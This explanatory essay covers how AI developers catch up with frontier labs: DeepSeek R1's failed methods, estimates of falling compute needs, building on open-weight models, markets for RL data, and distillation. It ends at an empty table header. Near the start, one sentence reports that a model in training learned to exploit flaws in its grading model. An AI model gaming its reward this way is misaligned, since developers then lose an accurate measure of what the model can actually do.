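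*DeepSeek-R1* lists tree search and process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. With process reward models, its researchers struggled to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the grading model, and retraining the grader took more compute. Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than chess. Limiting the branches left the model stuck on mediocre solutions, and the second model needed to judge partial answers was hard to train. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't rule out building a good reasoning model with either approach.

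A simpler method worked. For R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required format, without scoring the reasoning itself. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The method was close to what OpenAI had described in its September 2024 announcement, so the hints were consistent with the right approach. But if DeepSeek tried the two expensive alternatives after that announcement, the hints had not been enough to rule them out. DeepSeek's paper places those failures in "the early stages" of R1's development without giving dates.

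### The four-minute mile as evidence

According to a popular story, runners thought a mile in under four minutes was impossible until Roger Bannister ran one in May 1954, after which many others quickly did the same. If it were true, it would be a clean example of an existence proof, because Bannister gave his rivals no new technology.

Runners followed Bannister under four minutes gradually, not in a flood. Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) counts only one other man, John Landy, who ran a mile in under four minutes in the rest of the 1954 season. Three more did so in 1955, all in the same race, and about two and a half years after Bannister's run the total was ten.

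The mile record had stood at 4:01.4 since 1945, but records at other distances stalled and recovered in much the same way. The 5,000-metre record stood for 12 years and then fell by 20 seconds between 1954 and 1956. Science of Running attributes the stall to the Second World War, which interrupted most athletes' careers, and the recovery to their return and to better training. The 1,500 metres is the most telling comparison because the equivalent of a four-minute mile there is about 3:42, a time with no special meaning. No one ran that time before Bannister's mile, though someone should have if runners had been physically ready and only the round number had held them back.

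Some evidence does suggest that Bannister's run helped others by showing that a four-minute mile was possible. National Review quotes Landy, 21 weeks before that run, comparing the last two seconds to "a brick wall", and Landy broke Bannister's record the month after it was set. Bannister himself thought the barrier had become psychological. But Landy had also said that someone else might manage it, so he doubted his own ability, not whether it could be done. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *A mile and a milestone*, track experts generally expected Bannister, Landy or the American Wes Santee to do it. CNN (2023) reports that all three were trying at the same time and that Santee never succeeded, even after the other two had.

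Experts put the chance of a four-minute mile close to 100% before Bannister ran one, so his success could do little to raise that estimate. The four-minute mile is therefore poor evidence that demonstrations speed up followers, and a better example of several people nearing the same goal.

### Following or finishing second

A developer that finishes second may have reached the result independently. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* calls this multiple discovery, which probably happens in part because both developers drew on the same earlier work. From the outside, it can look just like fast following.

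Release dates can be misleading, as the drug industry shows. Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015) reports that, for 2005 to 2011, 90% of later drugs of a given type had at least begun human trials or applied to begin them before US regulators approved the first drug of that type. Most of the companies were racing, not waiting to copy an approved product, though later drugs are often dismissed as imitations. Some could still have been following, since early trial results or patents can encourage rivals long before approval.

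Reasoning models fit this pattern to some extent. Cloutier and colleagues note that every major AI developer was publishing research on longer thinking by mid-2024, before o1 appeared. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, earlier that year. It released R1-Lite-Preview only about two months after o1-preview.

Even so, DeepSeek could have started in September. R1's final runs took only 147,000 chip-hours, about three days on the 2,048 chips that trained V3, so even two months could have left time for failed experiments. The dates fit both explanations, and o1 may only have led DeepSeek to put more effort into work it had already begun.

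The lag between a demonstration and its reproduction doesn't show how much time the demonstration saved, because that depends on when the follower would have succeeded without it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. If it would otherwise have released R1 ten months after o1-preview, o1 saved it six months, but if it would have released R1 in January anyway, o1 saved it no time.

OpenAI announced the large language model GPT-3 in 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest factor that sped up the development of similar models. DeepMind and Google seem to have lacked mainly the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. The author's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.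 Across all the developers studied, however, the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by a shortage of machine learning and engineering expertise.

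## Published methods and the falling compute needed for a known capability

Compute was the main obstacle for developers trying to match GPT-3, but the amount they needed soon fell. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Costs fell faster in image recognition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to label 93% of the pictures in the ImageNet benchmark correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

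Pilz and colleagues use *compute efficiency* to mean the relation between what a developer spends on training compute and the performance it gets:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

The inner function, f_h, is hardware price performance, which converts dollars into operations. For AI chips, it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The outer function, f_a, is algorithmic efficiency, which converts operations into performance. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed for the ImageNet result about every nine months. Catch-up efficiency concerns only algorithmic efficiency, while chip export controls act on hardware price performance.

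### The access effect and the performance effect

Rising compute efficiency has two effects in this model. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that developers can reach higher performance on a given budget.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10 and a university laboratory has 1. With current methods, a certain capability takes 100 units, so only the leader can reach it. If better methods cut that to 10 units, the follower can reach it too. But if the same methods make all of the leader's compute ten times as effective, its 100 units now do what 1,000 would have done before, which may be enough for a new capability. Another tenfold improvement cuts the requirement for the old capability to 1 unit, which the laboratory has, and raises the leader's effective compute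 to 10,000. Throughout, the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, so it keeps reaching new capabilities before the follower does.

Old capabilities can spread quickly while the gap at the frontier widens, because leaders also buy more chips, which the example leaves out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 25 months, and a leader whose compute grew fivefold a year would have 29 times as much by then. A follower that stayed at 10 units would still reach the old capability, but the leader's advantage in effective compute would have grown from 10 times to nearly 300.

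### Estimates of catch-up efficiency

Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls range from about 3× to 60× a year. A 3× fall means that a third of the compute is enough a year later. The best-known figure is 3×, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. It matches RAND's halving time of about eight months.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, get a similar result from different data. They analyzed how the scores of 809 non-reasoning models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, varied with training compute, release date and developer. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

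The next estimate, 6×, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, and the quality of its methods, b:

C = k log F + b

Ho and colleagues estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Across three generations of Llama, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k was estimated from only 12 models. Using each generation alone gives 5× for the first, 4× for the second and 20× for the third, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference.

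The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he picked several capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16× fall in compute per year, and an average using weights he chose was about 60×. His forecast for the following year was lower, at about 20×, because he also took earlier studies into account.

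As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better on the tests with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 46-fold reduction per year. However, it wrote about seven times as much text to complete them.

One objection in the comments on Scher's analysis was that comparing training compute alone understates the compute a reasoning model uses, because the model does some of its work when it answers. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks or let test questions into the training data. One critic objected to the spread of the results, with slopes for single capability levels ranging from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. The same critic attributed the high average to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute for what they could do. Scher reran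 the analysis without them and got an average of 44× and the same median, and the critic withdrew that objection. The two disagreed more about the method than about the likely rate. For one particular capability, Scher forecast that the compute needed would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews these studies and guesses a rate of 10× a year once all training, including reinforcement learning, is counted. Ho also worked on the 3× and 6× estimates. He reports a criticism that the 3× paper wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time, an assumption that might have inflated its growth rate as much as ninefold.

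If the compute needed for a capability falls by a constant factor each year, it reaches a tenth of the original amount after 12 / log₁₀(factor) months. That is about 25 months at 3× a year and about 9 months at 20×.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range | Months until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× | 15 |
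| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | | 10 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 2–200× | 9 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | | 7 |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. Scher's forecast alone runs from 5 months to more than three years. Official sources also differ. The *International AI Safety Report*, which cites only the 2024 research, gives 2× to 6×, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3× to 60×.

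### Why catching up is faster than advancing

These rates measure how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. They don't measure how quickly the frontier would advance if leaders stopped adding compute, which is probably slower. Measuring that would require scaling up an old training recipe to modern size, which nobody has reason to pay for.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the period, and that increase was enough to account for the whole improvement. But the compute major developers needed to reach a low score of 15% fell 50-fold. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's guess because OpenAI hasn't published one, but compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left out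 all such guesses.

One reason for the difference is that the first model to reach a capability is often wasteful, because its developer wants to get there and can economise later. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year, but Epoch AI doubts that the gap between the two models reflects real progress in methods. Another reason is that experiments on small models take less compute, so a developer can try many more variations.

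Distillation also helps followers catch up, but it can make estimates of catch-up efficiency misleading because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train, which looks like a 33-fold saving. But a developer without BERT would have had to train BERT first, using 103% of BERT's compute in total.

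Ho and colleagues therefore left out distilled models, though developers often don't disclose which models those are. Scher kept them in, arguing that followers do use existing models. His choice makes sense for estimating how much compute a follower needs while it has access to a stronger model, but it is a poor guide to how far better methods alone have reduced the need for compute. Some of the reduction would disappear if the leader cut off access.

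These rates can help explain how R1 matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Most of R1's compute went into V3, which DeepSeek released seven months after GPT-4o, the presumed base of o1. Over seven months, general progress at 10× a year would cut the compute needed about fourfold, and at 20× nearly sixfold. Only the 60× rate would cut it tenfold. Unless that rate is right, DeepSeek did better than the general trend, OpenAI's models took more compute than necessary, or the estimate for o1 is too high.

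### Methods in print

Developers can learn a method most cheaply from a paper or technical report. Two of DeepSeek's methods show how much others can learn from a few pages. The first, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. As a model writes, it stores numbers about every earlier word for reference, and in long texts these numbers take up much of a chip's memory. MLA compresses them and works from the smaller version.

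The second is GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. Common earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well the model would do on each question, and rewarded the model for beating the prediction. GRPO removes the need for that network by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below, before a final rescaling.

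American developers could read both papers as easily as Chinese developers could. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, based the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models on GRPO. It is harder to say what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google took from DeepSeek, because they publish so little about their own models.

Leading American developers used to be more open. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues wrote that year that frontier developers in general had become reluctant to share even a model's architecture or training compute, and gave competition and the risk of misuse as reasons. New methods then had to spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and people changing jobs.

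Less publication by leaders should slow followers, but it hasn't stopped them. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier developer pulls ahead with a new kind of model, then rivals work out the key advances and catch up. For the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach the 15% score, Mertens and colleagues attribute about half of the methods' contribution to progress shared across the field and half to advantages of particular companies. Their regression measures only what improved for everyone, so the shared half can't all be credited to papers.

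Published methods may now help the leaders more than the followers. DeepSeek publishes its methods and OpenAI mostly doesn't, so OpenAI can learn more from DeepSeek's papers than DeepSeek can from OpenAI's.

### The symmetry objection

If a leader and a follower both adopt a method that doubles what they get from each chip, the leader keeps the same advantage. Epoch AI uses this argument against the idea that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

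Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and has found a method that doubles the value of compute. Its advantage in effective compute is then 20 to 1. When the follower copies the method, the copying gain, M, is 2, and the advantage falls to 10 to 1, which is the full difference in hardware. Copying a method can remove the leader's advantage in efficiency, but to get below 10 to 1 the follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader.

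Some shared methods help the leader more than the follower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If a follower training at the smaller size and a leader training at the larger both switched from the LSTM to the transformer, the 30-fold gap in their compute would become a gap of about 120-fold in effective compute. The paper estimates that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale. This conclusion is tentative because the paper's experiments stop at 10¹⁸ operations and it extrapolates from them to 10²³, the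 size of real models.

The symmetry objection also does not account for the fact that a follower needs less compute for search and can put a larger share into the final run. If OpenAI had ten times MiniMax's total R&D compute and both divided it in the proportions Denain and Wu found, the gap in final runs would be only 4.2 to 1. If the follower divided its compute as Zhipu did, the gap would be 7.8 to 1. The follower's advantage is therefore modest in Zhipu's case, and MiniMax's figure includes its video models.

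The gap in test scores between a leader and a follower can shrink even if the ratio of their compute stays the same. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would make about 1.4 times as many errors. The gap is four percentage points when the leader gets 10% of the questions wrong and the follower gets 14% wrong, but less than half a point when their error rates are 1% and 1.4%.

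Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between leader and follower eventually disappears, even if the leader's compute keeps growing faster. On a measure without a limit, the gap normally persists unless the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In their example, a software engineer who checks an AI model's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time will eventually do almost as well with the follower's model. Another engineer, who wants to hand over the longest possible task, will continue to do better with the leader's.

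## Building on open-weight models and second-hand data

A developer that learns a method from a paper still has to pay for the training run. Starting from an open-weight model avoids part of that cost.

### What a downloaded model saves

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched a programming model, Composer 2. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but did not say so in the announcement. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot did not object. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), described Cursor's access as part of an authorized partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

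Cursor's most obvious saving was the pre-training run. Dataconomy quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Robinson was answering critics and had reason to stress Cursor's own share, but his figure allows a rough estimate of the saving. The base model, Kimi K2.5, is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token (a word or part of one), so only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites an Nvidia document that puts the last stage of Kimi K2.5's pre-training at about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that stage alone took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If Robinson is right, Cursor added at least 8.6 × 10²⁴ of its own, about twice what Epoch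 AI estimates for all of R1, so building on an open model can still take a lot of compute.

At the rates in DeepSeek's accounts, Moonshot's training run of 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $4 million. The experiments behind the run probably cost more. If Moonshot divided its spending as MiniMax or Zhipu did, it spent $14 million to $30 million on other R&D compute, though some of that went to later stages of training that Cursor had to work out for itself.

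In the earlier worked example, the follower spent 0.3 times as much as the leader, mostly on search. If a downloaded model saves the follower a quarter of the cost of its final run, that ratio falls only to 0.275. If half of its search would have been about pre-training and it can skip that too, the ratio falls to 0.175.

The follower also gets an architecture that someone else has tested at full size, and often the software to run it. Serving a model with a trillion parameters requires dividing it among many chips and managing their memory, and a new design may need new code. Outsiders write this code for popular open models. When the American company Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling in 2026, four widely used software packages supported it on the first day, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

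### From base model to programming agent

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor adapted Kimi. Cursor first compared several base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It then continued pre-training Kimi on data that was mostly code. Most of this stage used passages of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the limit to 256,000, and a brief round of fine-tuning covered specific coding tasks. Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the finished model faster.

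Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, using the same tools customers have. As training went on, Cursor gave the model more of the harder tasks. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, 37% higher than its predecessor, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor built that benchmark from its own engineers' work, so the score is not independent evidence.

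The gains from reinforcement learning depend on the base model. Methods like GRPO compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, report that developers want tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is only 6%, and most of the compute spent on the task is wasted. Training on easier tasks can gradually bring harder ones within reach, but a better base model can start with harder tasks.

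Cursor tested this on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pre-training, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. This result fits the reasoning above, though it comes from only three copies of one model.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or only makes it choose more reliably among those it could already find. One test is best-of-K, which counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. If training only improved the choice, the average score should rise while best-of-K stayed about the same. Both rose for Composer 2, and Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new solutions. But this doesn't settle the question, because best-of-K can also rise when a model gets better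 at finding solutions it could already reach. For example, a model that solves a task in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%.

Factual knowledge seems to depend more on pre-training. Thinking Machines gave the same later training to Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion. They did about equally well on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (87.2% and 88.3%), but on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, Inkling scored 43.9% and Inkling-Small 20.9%. Thinking Machines had also improved the small model's pre-training, so size was not the only difference. Still, a follower that downloads a small base model can probably give it strong reasoning much more easily than broad knowledge.

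This helps explain why small reasoning models were among the first products of open weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 on reasoning generated by R1. The extra training was cheap only because R1 already existed. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes DeepSeek's claim that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini.

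Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says it started from the same Kimi model as Composer 2 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. If so, that training used nearly twice as much compute as Cursor's training for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's independent index of coding agents. Even so, Cursor has begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. As a developer does more of its own training, starting from a borrowed model saves a smaller share of the cost, but that model's size and knowledge still limit what the developer can build.

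### Borrowing a design or a dataset

A developer can also copy an open model's architecture and train its own parameters, which is easily confused with reusing the weights. AI Proem reported unverified claims, heard in Beijing, that Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 were "built on" DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2, and that many Chinese developers found it more productive to wait for DeepSeek's next release than to do their own pre-training. Moonshot can't simply have continued training V3 to make Kimi K2.5, because V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. Moonshot may well have borrowed the design, but it paid for its own pre-training. One AI Proem reader asked why Kimi and GLM kept beating DeepSeek on benchmarks if their developers were waiting for DeepSeek.

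Inkling is better documented. Thinking Machines says the model's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, with changes such as a different way of encoding word positions. The company pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This fine-tuning took only a small fraction of the compute used after pre-training. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

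The borrowed data could have helped more than its share of compute suggests, because a model that has seen good examples succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. By the company's own figures, Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5, scoring 97.1% to Kimi's 95.8% on the 2026 AIME problems and 77.6% to 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. These scores don't show how much of Inkling's performance came from Kimi, since Inkling's reasoning kept improving throughout reinforcement learning.

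### The second-hand market

Developers also buy material for reinforcement learning (RL). An *RL environment* is a simulated setting in which a model practises, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with a bug. Each task has an instruction and a way to grade the result. Unlike in distillation, the model learns from its own attempts, and the developer has to supply compute for all of them.

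Vendors can sell the same environment or dataset more than once. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than 35 companies that sell environments. The known prices come from a few interviews and anecdotes:

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
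| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee, Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees, Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, Barber and Denain |
| Labelled dataset, exclusive for one to two months | About $10 million | Off-the-record accounts, AI Proem |
| Part of that dataset afterwards | $1 million to $2 million | Off-the-record accounts, AI Proem |

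Only the last two rows include both a price and a delay, and they don't establish how large the discount is. If the later buyer gets half of the dataset for $1 million to $2 million, it pays 20 to 40% of that half's original price. If it gets only a tenth for the same amount, it pays at least the original price of that tenth. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a hypothetical example of a follower buying the same material months later for a tenth of the price.

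Cheaper tasks also reduce a follower's total cost by a smaller percentage than the discount, because the follower still has to train on them. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task. Suppose a task costs $2,000 with exclusive rights and $400 without. Including compute, the first buyer pays $4,400 and the follower pays $2,800. The 80% discount on the task cuts the total by only 36%, and the follower needs as many chips as the first buyer.

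Chinese developers seem to buy a lot of this material. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, the Bosnian edition's account of a Forbes investigation, cites industry sources who estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. It lists Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the vendors, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the customers. Some of the contracts are for off-the-shelf datasets that the vendors can sell to several buyers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese developers.

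The $500 million figure has appeared in many places, but much of the coverage goes back to Forbes, so the repetition adds little support. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), for example, takes it from an advocacy group that cites Forbes. The same article reports that AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese developers, and that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them, which would be at most about $10 million for the quarter. Together these account for less than a fifth of the total. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the $500 million covers more than RL environments and that there is no separate estimate for them. The total also doesn't show how much of the material American developers had bought first.

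There is even less evidence of how much the purchases help. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that its environments "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They don't test this claim, but Lawfare has since repeated it to argue for restricting such sales. Kourabi and Patel also write that most environment companies work under exclusive contracts, which would limit resale unless the exclusivity expires. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. These developers can still use environments to produce worked examples, but they benefit less from them than frontier developers do.

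AI Proem's anecdotes suggest that part of a follower's lag is the time spent waiting for exclusivity to end, then buying the data and training on it. This could account for a few months of lag in skills that respond well to later training, such as using software tools, but it would explain much less of any lag in pre-training.

### Who depends on whom

American developers now build on Chinese weights more than Chinese developers build on American ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Luong reports that in August 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These counts don't distinguish a hobbyist's experiment from a product with millions of users. There is less evidence about businesses.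 Luong mentions that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and that a partner at one venture capital firm roughly estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese base models.

A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer never releases another. Sequoia worries that the company's products would fall behind, because American companies rely on each new Chinese release as a better base and a source of training data. They can legally train on Kimi's outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of theirs. Sequoia also cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, although they have announced no decision. Cursor's plans suggest that a company with enough money and chips can switch to pre-training its own models, but most startups have neither.

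American open weights have become less useful for Chinese developers to build on. DeepSeek built some of its small reasoning models on Llama 3, and Luong notes that Chinese developers have fine-tuned many Western models. But in Thinking Machines' own comparison, Inkling trails Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on most tests of reasoning and coding. Inkling is stronger in audio, scoring 56.6% on one benchmark compared with 24.3% for Alibaba's open Qwen3-Omni, so a Chinese developer working on speech could still save some effort by starting from it.

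American releases probably contribute more through software and documentation. PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building neural networks, came from Meta. Olmo 3's developers published details of their experiments along with the weights, so others can learn which settings worked without repeating every trial. For data, Chinese developers mostly depend on American vendors, although Kourabi and Patel report that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper domestic competitors. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, describes the trade as ordinary commerce in which American companies provide expert work and Chinese companies provide cheap large-scale labelling.

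## Training on a rival model's answers

Chinese developers pay American vendors for worked examples, but a frontier model can also write them. Training another model on those examples is called distillation. It helps a follower more than a leader, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from, so the symmetry objection to copied methods doesn't apply. Leaders also distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but they have to build the large ones first.

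### From probabilities to text

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the original technique, the weaker model (the student) learns to match all of the stronger model's (the teacher's) probabilities. For a language model, training reduces this quantity at each position in the text:

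−Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token w, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose that after "The film was", the teacher gives 60% to "good", 30% to "long" and 10% to "dull". The student learns all three numbers from a single example.

Companies that sell access to a model generally don't reveal these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text. This training reduces −log q(w) only for the token the teacher wrote. If that token was "good", the student learns nothing from the example about how "long" compares with "dull". Over thousands of similar sentences, words appear roughly in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so the student can learn much the same thing from text, but it needs more examples. Lambert prefers to call this method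 synthetic data, and thinks it is arguably the most useful one AI researchers have for improving models day to day.

A rival's model can also help without writing any of the training text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes developers using stronger models to remove errors from their data and to grade their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading takes a capable model when the task is too complex for a simple program to check, such as judging whether a whole codebase still works properly after translation into another programming language.

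### What the teacher's answers save

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute when a model rarely succeeds. A model that solves a task in 2% of its attempts needs 50 attempts on average to get one success. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. If every attempt is equally long, finding one success and training on it takes 50 × 2 + 6 = 106 operations per active parameter for each token of the solution. A student model that gets the solution from a teacher only has to train on it, which takes 6 operations, or about an eighteenth as many. If the student already solves the task half the time, finding a success itself and training on it takes only 10 operations, so using the teacher's solution saves much less.

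The leader already did the trial and error when it trained the teacher. The follower also uses someone else's chips, since the teacher runs in an American data centre. CNAS argues that this frees Chinese developers' scarce compute for other work. Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for any developer with more money than chips. Producing synthetic data can take a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team, which Lambert worked with, used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, as well as cloud credits, to produce theirs.

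In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared the two ways to train a student, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after fine-tuning on text from R1. DeepSeek concluded that small models would need enormous compute to learn by reinforcement learning alone, and might still do worse than fine-tuned ones.

A follower that wants to match the frontier still needs reinforcement learning. Most of the compute in that stage goes to generating attempts, and Lambert points out that the model in training has to generate these itself rather than take them from a rival's model. The rival's answers mainly give the follower's model a better start. If training on them raises its success rate on a task from 0.1% to 3%, it can begin to learn from its own attempts.

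The examples also have to suit the student. Lambert reports many cases where a particular teacher's text unexpectedly made the student worse, and he considers choosing and mixing the data a research problem in itself. In the cost formula, distillation lowers the cost of the follower's final training run, F′, but adds to I, the cost of learning to use what it copies.

### R1's smaller students

Epoch AI compares R1's scores with those of the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning:

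| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
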